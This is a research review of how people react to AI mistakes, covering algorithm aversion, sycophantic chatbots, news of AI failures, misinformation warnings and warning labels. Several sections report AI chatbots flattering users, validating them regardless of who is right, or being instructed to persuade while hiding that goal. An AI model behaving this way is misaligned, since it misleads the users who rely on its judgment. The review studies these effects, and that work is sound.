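People sometimes overreact to an AI's mistakes. In forecasting experiments, many people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err, even though its forecasts were better than their own. Studies of chatbots and generative AI have found less evidence of overreaction. Most participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. People who watched a diagram tool fail lowered their bids for it by less than its failure rate alone would suggest.

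### A model that outperformed its users

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the alternative, especially after seeing it err. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and used data such as test scores and work experience to forecast how business students had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data.

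The first experiment began with an unpaid practice round of forecasts about 15 students. Some participants saw the model's forecasts, some made their own, some did both, and some skipped the round. Those who took part learned each student's real result straight away. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for all ten of the model's next forecasts or all ten of their own, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

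People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. According to a review by Kluver, also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, roughly 60–70% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on them.

Choosing against the model cost participants money. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 49 cents and 30 cents. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet participants in this group were among the least likely to choose it. Participants also avoided the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own work cannot fully explain the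 aversion.

Participants did not conclude that the model was worse than they were. In the larger airline experiment, they estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

| | Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | Estimate by people who had seen both perform | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

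People were right to lose some faith in the model, since even those who had seen it perform expected more than twice as many exact answers as it gave. They still expected it to do nearly twice as well as they would. But their payment depended on which forecaster was better, so being disappointed in the model was no reason to choose a worse one. Most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

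One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. But learning could hardly have helped them here, because they received no feedback during the paid forecasts. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a later explanation by Dietvorst and Bharti, in which people accept some very bad human forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This explanation doesn't fit well with the larger airline experiment, where every group thought the model was more likely than the participant to produce a perfect forecast.

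The experiments show that people became less willing to rely on the model, which is a change in response bias. The experiments cannot show whether sensitivity also changed, because participants had to choose between the model and the human before seeing any of the forecasts that counted towards their pay.

### Before people see a mistake

People often prefer an algorithm's advice when they have not yet seen it fail. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. When participants guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 if it was attributed to other people. The gap was similar when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues also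 asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to rely more on the advice from other people.

The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants were not told how accurate the algorithm had been. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model perform likewise either preferred it or were roughly indifferent.

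Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgement.

People can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it almost completely. They gave it a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one randomly chosen person.

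Experts were less receptive to advice than the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether from people or an algorithm. This resembles blanket discounting, although they had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Most of the advice in these experiments was good, so they show little about whether people could have recognised bad advice.

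### Errors by a generative AI tool

Unlike a statistical model, whose forecasts are nearly always slightly wrong, a generative AI tool may complete one task perfectly and fail at the next, even one a person would find easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 US adults responded to such failures.

Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one. A successful diagram earned them $0.50. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, it is best to bid exactly what the chance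 is worth. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk and expects the observed success rate to continue, that is the success rate multiplied by $0.50:

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate | Bid as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

More failures led to lower bids, but the bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents. People undervalued the tool most when it worked best. They may have bid low because they distrusted the AI, disliked the gamble or doubted their own instructions. Ten attempts is a small sample, so people with firm prior expectations had reason to change their bids only a little. Even so, these figures don't suggest that people overreacted to the extra failures.

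Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to do more harm because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after easy-task failures and $0.25 after hard-task failures, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks.

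Participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them followed a different pattern from their bids. The ratings fell more after failures on easy tasks than after failures on harder ones, though the difference was only just significant.

If people learned where the tool fails, those who had seen it fail only on simple diagrams would bid less to use it on simple diagrams than on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues compare bids averaged over all the new diagrams, so their results show that people became less willing to use the tool overall, but cannot show whether they learned where it fails.

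A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined whether people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. Anthis and colleagues also cite this work, and attribute teams' failure to do so partly to people responding badly to AI errors. Trusting an AI too much or too little can cause such a failure, so team performance alone does not show which is the bigger problem.

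### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) appears to show that people reject correct AI advice far more often than they follow incorrect advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Each person judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct.

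| Share of trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| "Algorithm aversion" (kept their answer when the advice was correct) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| "Automation bias" (changed their answer to match incorrect advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |

Each row is a share of all the trials analysed, including those where that row's error was impossible. The advice was correct in about half of the public's 1,592 trials, so the 718 cases counted as aversion would be about 90% of the trials with correct advice, which is implausibly high.

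Many of these people probably kept their answers because the AI agreed with them. According to the paper, the analysis included only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easy trials each, about 45% of them with AI advice, would produce roughly 1,580 easy trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed. That is almost exactly the number analysed, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 45% figure does not show how often people reject corrections, and the study does not establish that underreliance is more common than overreliance.

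There is better evidence that the groups differed in how often they followed incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer in 18.2% of trials and cadets did so in 8.3%, adjusted for differences such as accuracy in the practice round. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may have helped, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

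The cadets' lower rate looks like better sensitivity, since they apparently made about as much use of correct advice as the public did. Confirming this would require a count of the cases in which correct advice called for a change. The cadets also probably needed less help to begin with, since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing.

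The experiment provides little evidence about how people react to AI mistakes, because Kahn and colleagues describe feedback only for the practice round, before participants saw any AI advice. They also acknowledge that participants may have kept their answers out of confidence in them rather than distrust of the AI.

### What one mistake should teach a user

Most of this research concerns advice that differs from the user's view. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between competing forecasts, and Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved towards an answer that was not their own. The diagram tool gave no opinion about the user's beliefs. These studies can show how people reject useful corrections, but they show much less about how people discount agreement.

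A sycophantic AI's mistakes will mostly be unwarranted approvals, and these call for a selective response. Suppose again that the café owner's assistant is equally likely to be always honest or always sycophantic. As before, an honest one approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The owner sees how the assistant judged somebody else's plan and how that plan turned out, then asks about a new plan with a 60% chance of being good:

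| What the owner has seen | Chance that the assistant is sycophantic | Belief in the new plan after approval | Belief in the new plan after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 16% |
| It approved a bad plan | 83% | 63% | 16% |
| It objected to a good plan | 0% | 87% | 16% |

After a mistaken approval, the owner should give the assistant's praise much less weight but still take its objections seriously. A mistaken objection should make its praise more convincing, because a sycophantic assistant would not have objected. Someone who loses faith in the assistant after any mistake would wrongly discount its objections in the first case and its praise in the second.

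The calculation leaves out incompetence, which would weaken both praise and objections as evidence. None of the experiments in this section tested whether people respond differently to mistaken approvals and mistaken objections.

### Letting users change the answer

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast students' scores on a mathematics test. In the first of three experiments, they told 288 participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could only choose whether to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes, such as moving each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

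Participants were considerably more likely to use the model when they could change its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people cared more about having some control than about how much they had. In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts had a higher opinion of it and were more likely to choose it again.

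*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of the participants who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Average error fell from 128 bicycles to 110. Charts explaining how the model worked had no significant effect on whether people used it. Participants had read about the model's average error but had not watched it make mistakes, so the result may not apply fully to people who have just seen an AI fail.

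The benefit came mainly because participants accepted the model more readily, and much less because they were good at spotting its errors. A third group saw every prediction and could change it by any amount. Their average error was 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model alone, so their changes made the predictions worse on average. Some individuals may have improved on the model. Of the 68 participants who beat it, 67 had access to its predictions, though some could have beaten it by luck over only 20 predictions.

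With a chatbot, this remedy of letting users adjust predictions could reintroduce sycophancy. Suppose a user expects 200 rentals and the model predicts 400. If the user can change the prediction by at most 50, the final figure is at least 350, which keeps most of the model's correction. A sycophantic chatbot that lowers its estimate to 200 when the user objects gives the same feeling of control but removes the correction. An assistant could avoid this by keeping its original estimate on the screen while the user edits a separate final answer.

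## Do publicised failures cause selective or blanket distrust?

Researchers do not appear to have tested how news of a chatbot's failure changes people's use of its correct and incorrect answers. Related experiments suggest that such news would make people distrust correct answers too. People generalised one government algorithm's failure to other agencies' algorithms, and people who read about misinformation became more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones. Most of these effects were modest, and the effects of reading about misinformation had disappeared a week later.

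### The missing experiment

A direct test would show some people a news story about a chatbot's failure and others an unrelated story, then give both groups a mix of correct and incorrect chatbot answers. If the failure story caused selective distrust, its readers would follow fewer incorrect answers than the other group but about as many correct ones. If it caused blanket distrust, they would follow fewer of both. To study sycophancy, researchers would also have to vary whether each answer agreed with the participant.

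*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle plausible but false answers from AI. None of the 18 studies it summarises used news of an AI failure. Participants mostly encountered errors during a task, and researchers varied features such as sources, explanations or warnings. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, so a study of news stories would need to measure reliance, doubt and checking.

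Other experiments have measured how often people follow correct and wrong AI advice, but without showing them a news story. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes one in which 359 people followed an AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62. Suppose a news story made these people warier but no better at telling correct advice from wrong, and halved the rate at which they followed wrong advice, to 40%. They would follow only 64% of correct advice. If the AI were right on 80 of 100 questions, the story would prevent 8 cases of overreliance and add 23 of underreliance.

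*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of 199 people who used a chatbot to search for information, found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A story that merely lowered trust might therefore help people when the chatbot is wrong but harm their accuracy when it is right. However, the study compared people who already differed in trust, so it does not show what would happen if their trust changed.

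Usage figures from the weeks around a publicised failure, such as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, could not show on their own whether distrust was selective or blanket. A fall in use would show that some people had lost trust, but not whether the advice they stopped using was good or bad.

### What a news story tells the reader

A report of one failed conversation shows that a kind of failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often that failure happens. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very reliable assistant would produce some failures worth reporting. OpenAI's admission that a version of GPT-4o was sycophantic was stronger evidence, because it concerned the model's general behaviour.

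Failures that attract attention may also be misleading. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) summarises a study in which people assumed that the same tasks are hard for AI and humans, and so read too much into AI's failures on tasks that people find easy. A chatbot's mistake in simple counting could then make readers doubt its legal or medical answers, even if it is good at those. The evidence is mixed, though. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures on easy diagrams did not lower people's bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

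### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied whether people generalise a reported failure to other systems. In 13 experiments, 3,724 people read nearly identical texts about a failure by either an algorithm or a person in a government agency. One text, based on a real news article, described how Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

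The table shows the average ratings in seven of the experiments, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail):

| Reported failure and participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 people | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Benefits for people on low incomes, 300 people | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud detection, 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
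| Unemployment benefits, 502 people | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits, 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints, 200 people | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Child protection, 200 people | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalise more from algorithms than from humans because they see algorithms as more alike. In the unemployment-benefits experiment, participants rated algorithms' similarity to one another at 5.60 out of 7 and people's at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no detectable difference.

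Telling people that the algorithms were different largely removed the effect. In an experiment with 403 people, some participants read that each state's contractors trained their own algorithms, which had very little in common. Their average rating for another algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who did not read this, and was no longer significantly higher than the rating for another person. People also expected fewer errors when another state's algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

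This kind of distrust could lead people to miss out on benefits or services. In three of the experiments, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for benefits or services that another algorithm would handle, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. The experiments measured stated intentions, and some people might have been less willing to deal with an algorithm even without the bad news.

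Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments cannot show how much the news raised expectations of another failure. They show only that participants considered another failure more likely from an algorithm than from a person. The experiments also measured distrust of a system as a whole, so they cannot show whether participants would have distrusted its correct decisions as much as its incorrect ones.

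Generalising from one system's failure to others is reasonable to the extent that the systems are alike, and chatbots may be more alike than different states' benefit calculators. Nearly all the models Parikh tested agreed more once the user had stated a choice. Someone who hears that one chatbot is sycophantic therefore has good reason to suspect the others, but less reason to assume they are equally sycophantic, since models' results on the FIGS benchmark differed widely.

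### When a new version replaces the old one

There also seems to be no direct test of whether distrust of one model carries over to a better successor. Longoni and colleagues studied transfer between agencies. Successive versions of a chatbot usually have more in common than two agencies' algorithms do, often sharing a name, developer and appearance, so distrust might carry over easily. A clear explanation of what had changed could limit this, as the explanation about different contractors did.

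A discount that was once correct can lose a user money after such a change. Suppose the café owner reads an accurate report that the assistant agrees automatically half the time, and an update then cuts that rate to one reply in ten. Praise from the new version should raise the owner's confidence in the plan from 60% to 83%, but an owner who still applies the old discount would stop at 70%. If the lease is worth signing only above 80%, as in the earlier example, this owner turns down a deal worth about €1,500 on average.

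The owner would not need to change how they weigh objections, because an objection deserves the same weight at either sycophancy rate. Someone who discounts only praise therefore has to revise only that discount when a new model arrives. But a user who discounts everything was already giving objections too little weight, and the new model makes their discount on praise too large as well.

### Warnings about false news

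The best-studied parallel is research on misinformation, where several experiments have measured belief in both true and false claims. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed Americans nine political headlines, three true and six false. Some participants first saw a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had used. On a four-point accuracy scale, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true headlines by 0.12. Both effects were very small, but the warning did not make people more selective.

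Tags on individual headlines worked better. Without a tag, 29% of participants thought a false headline was accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false". The tags did not measurably lower belief in true headlines. When some headlines were tagged "Rated false", the general warning no longer seemed to lower belief in true headlines, perhaps because the tags showed people which headlines to doubt.

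Specific labels may lead people to assume that a false headline without one has passed a check. Earlier research found a small effect of this kind, and Clayton and colleagues' estimate was similar but too imprecise to confirm it. A news story about one company's chatbot could likewise make its rivals seem safer, the opposite of the transfer that Longoni and colleagues describe.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, came closer to testing the effect of news coverage. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

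In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and in true claims by 0.13. Hoes and colleagues also tested coverage explaining that misinformation is not widespread. It lowered belief in false claims by 0.27 points, but lowered belief in true ones by the same 0.13. Only the fact-checks significantly improved discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. In Poland, ordinary coverage made discernment worse, and in Hong Kong none of the posts significantly affected belief in true or false claims.

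Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared. If the effects of news about chatbots fade as quickly, a single story would not protect or harm users for long, though repeated coverage might.

They also point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. An equal loss of belief in both can therefore do more harm than good. The same applies to an AI whose answers are usually correct.

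### Can training make people more selective?

Some researchers have tried to teach people how misinformation works before they encounter it, an approach known as inoculation. In games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn about common techniques for misleading people. Early studies concluded that the games helped people detect false news, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* and disputed that conclusion.

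Their method separates sensitivity from response bias by using people's ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Each point on the rating scale can serve as the cut-off for counting an item as believed, and each cut-off gives the share of true items and the share of false items that people believed. Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which measures sensitivity without the d′ formula's assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

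When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but led them to call more of both false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that this could be either because players demanded more evidence before believing anything or because all news came to look less credible to them. They also argue that rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. For example, they think rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is more harmful than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

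*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger body of evidence. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved sensitivity without making people more suspicious in general. An analysis this large is good evidence that inoculation can work, but it does not settle whether *Bad News* does, because four replications that used more true items found that the game lowered belief in true and false posts about equally.

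The games may have needed feedback. In other experiments, players who practised on examples and learned whether they were right became better at telling true news from false, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's track record affected people only when they learned the correct answers, although in that study the feedback changed only how readily people accepted advice.

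Training about AI has had similarly mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school students. Afterwards, the students accepted fewer prompts that were too vague to produce a good answer, and asked more follow-up questions. But they were not clearly better than other students at telling vague prompts from precise ones. Much of the change may therefore have been general caution.

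Specific information about an AI's failures seems to help more than a general warning. In research reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, a standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier attempt to teach people an AI's failure patterns improved their accuracy when they classified images with AI help, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model. It argues that the approach can still work if the patterns cover enough of the model's errors. It also questions the use of accuracy to measure success, because people may correctly distrust the model but still get the question wrong if they cannot solve it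 themselves.

News coverage can give readers either kind of information. A report that chatbots get things wrong is like the general warning, and gives readers no reason to treat one reply differently from another. A report that a particular chatbot agrees with whatever users say describes a pattern, so a reader who understands it can doubt the chatbot's praise without doubting its objections.

People who learn about sycophancy can also change how they question the AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After participants received training in how to write prompts, which for some focused on sycophancy, the AI copied their incorrect rankings less often. Their errors still got into its advice, so the training did not remove the need to discount its agreement.

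### Where the parallel with AI agreement is weak

Selective distrust is, in principle, easier with sycophantic AI than with false headlines. Whether a headline is false doesn't depend on who reads it, so readers have to judge it by its content, which is difficult if they know little about the subject. A sycophantic reply depends on what the user has said, so users can also consider whether it agrees with them. The misinformation experiments may therefore exaggerate how indiscriminately people would distrust AI after reading about sycophancy.

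People often fail to use this clue, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues showed. Users may also want to believe a reply about their own plan or quarrel more than they want to believe a headline. Clayton and colleagues found that warnings worked about equally well whether or not a headline suited people's politics. But many participants were probably unfamiliar with the headlines, whereas people usually know and care about their own plans.

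The experiments also asked people to judge accuracy, which may have made them more critical than usual. Blanchard and colleagues note that people trying to complete a task rarely assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A café owner drafting a budget may remember a news story about sycophancy and still not think of it when the assistant praises the budget.

### Distrust and use are both widespread

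Many Americans view AI negatively but use it anyway. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), also from Pew, reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes a similar contrast across several polls, in which more people ask chatbots about their health but remain sceptical of AI companies.

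In an Elon University survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, compared with 52% in early 2025. The figure is higher than Pew's, and different definitions of use probably explain some of the gap. GPT-4o was withdrawn during this period, so the publicity did not stop overall growth, though it might have slowed it. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

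These opinions can be consistent with using AI. Someone can expect AI to harm society and still find it helpful for writing a letter, and the people who use it most may not be the ones who distrust it. Questions about society or AI companies also provide little evidence of how much people believe a particular answer from an AI.

Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that this share has risen slightly since 2025, and that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure doesn't show whether users distrust chatbots selectively, completely or hardly at all, because the same reply could come from people who check doubtful answers and trust the rest, people who distrust every answer, or people who notice errors only occasionally and believe everything else.

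## Do warnings about sycophancy reduce its influence?

Warnings about sycophancy slightly lower people's opinion of a sycophantic AI, but researchers have not found that these warnings reliably weaken its influence. By contrast, warnings that an AI may be trying to change someone's mind have cut its influence by about half. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI only flattered or persuaded, so they cannot show whether a warning also makes people ignore good advice.

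### Four versions of a banner

The largest test of a warning label is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", so its agreement gave no information about who was right.

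Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being.

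The banner that only identified the AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of the chatbot. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner.

Participants also rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how each banner changed these ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

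| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI label only | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but the warnings may still have had a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth finding. Only two of the six intervals, both for willingness to repair the conflict, exclude a benefit that large. The other four reach 0.15 or more, one of them only just.

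Even the most favourable figure in the table, a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations, would leave most of sycophancy's influence in place. In the similar experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their own quarrel with a sycophantic AI felt 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used a critical one. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, which would be large for such a scale, the reduction would be only 0.4 points.

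The contrast between what people thought of the AI and how it influenced them is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Each of the two sycophancy warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, a significant effect. They also lowered people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but these effects were not significant. The estimates are too close to show that the warnings affected perceived objectivity more than the feeling of being in the right. The contrast is clearer for willingness to repair the conflict, where the estimate was slightly above zero for one warning and slightly below zero for the other.

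The chatbot may also have had less influence for a warning to remove than the comparison with a critical AI suggests. Someone who was sure they were right before the chat would still be sure afterwards, even if they ignored the chatbot's agreement. The experiment had no group that talked to a balanced AI or to no AI, so it could not measure how much conviction the chatbot added. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), an earlier study with the same lead author, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives, to isolate the effect of affirmation.

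Labels seem to do no better in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence sycophantic AI causes.

### Why the influence might survive a warning

People may fail to notice sycophancy when it is directed at them. A preprint by Rathje and colleagues, which PsyPost quotes, refers to people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". The banners lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity only slightly, so they may have done too little to help people notice sycophancy.

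Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which a warning does not change. This would resemble insincere flattery between people, which can make a good impression even when the recipient sees through it. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, because the warnings lowered trust but did not reduce the feeling of being understood.

However, Rathje and colleagues' experiment suggests a different cause. One-sided facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme, and a warning does not remove those facts. Someone who has read three reasons why they owe a friend no apology still has those reasons after they stop trusting the chatbot that supplied them.

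People may also believe that they earned the praise. They can consistently think that a chatbot flatters people who are wrong and that it agreed with them because they were right, as did the participant in Sun and Wang's experiment who credited their own "good points". The banner's phrase "even when you are wrong" gives such people little reason to worry. Their mistake is to count the agreement as extra evidence, since the chatbot would have agreed whether or not they were right.

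People may also accept the warning but think it applies only to others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues compare it to preventive health, where people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible. To test this, researchers could take a participant who has asked an AI about a quarrel, give the same AI the other person's account, and show the participant that it agrees with that person too.

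Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding how the system works, which earlier research has linked to more reliance on AI advice. But warnings did not significantly increase the AI's influence in any of their results.

The banners also left people with the difficult task of estimating how often the AI is sycophantic. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model protects herself by revising her estimate of this rate after each reply. Users warned that an AI "may" agree too readily learn only that the rate is above zero, and must still estimate how high it is.

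### Warnings about persuasion

People respond more strongly when a warning concerns an attempt to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model usually argued against the participant's opinion, but for people near the middle of the scale it argued for a randomly chosen side.

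Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Without this warning, participants' opinions moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the model argued for. Warnings reduced this shift by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned beforehand which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

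*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a reduction of about the same size among 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

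| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People who saw the instructions mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, a larger reduction than any within Ibrahim and colleagues' intervals for a sycophancy warning.

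One explanation for the difference is that people can discount an opponent's arguments and still keep their own opinion, but discounting a flatterer means losing support for it. This would explain why Marvel and Ju's labels failed even though the topic was political. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure's effect depended on how much people already supported the policy. If people were mainly defending their own views, it should have.

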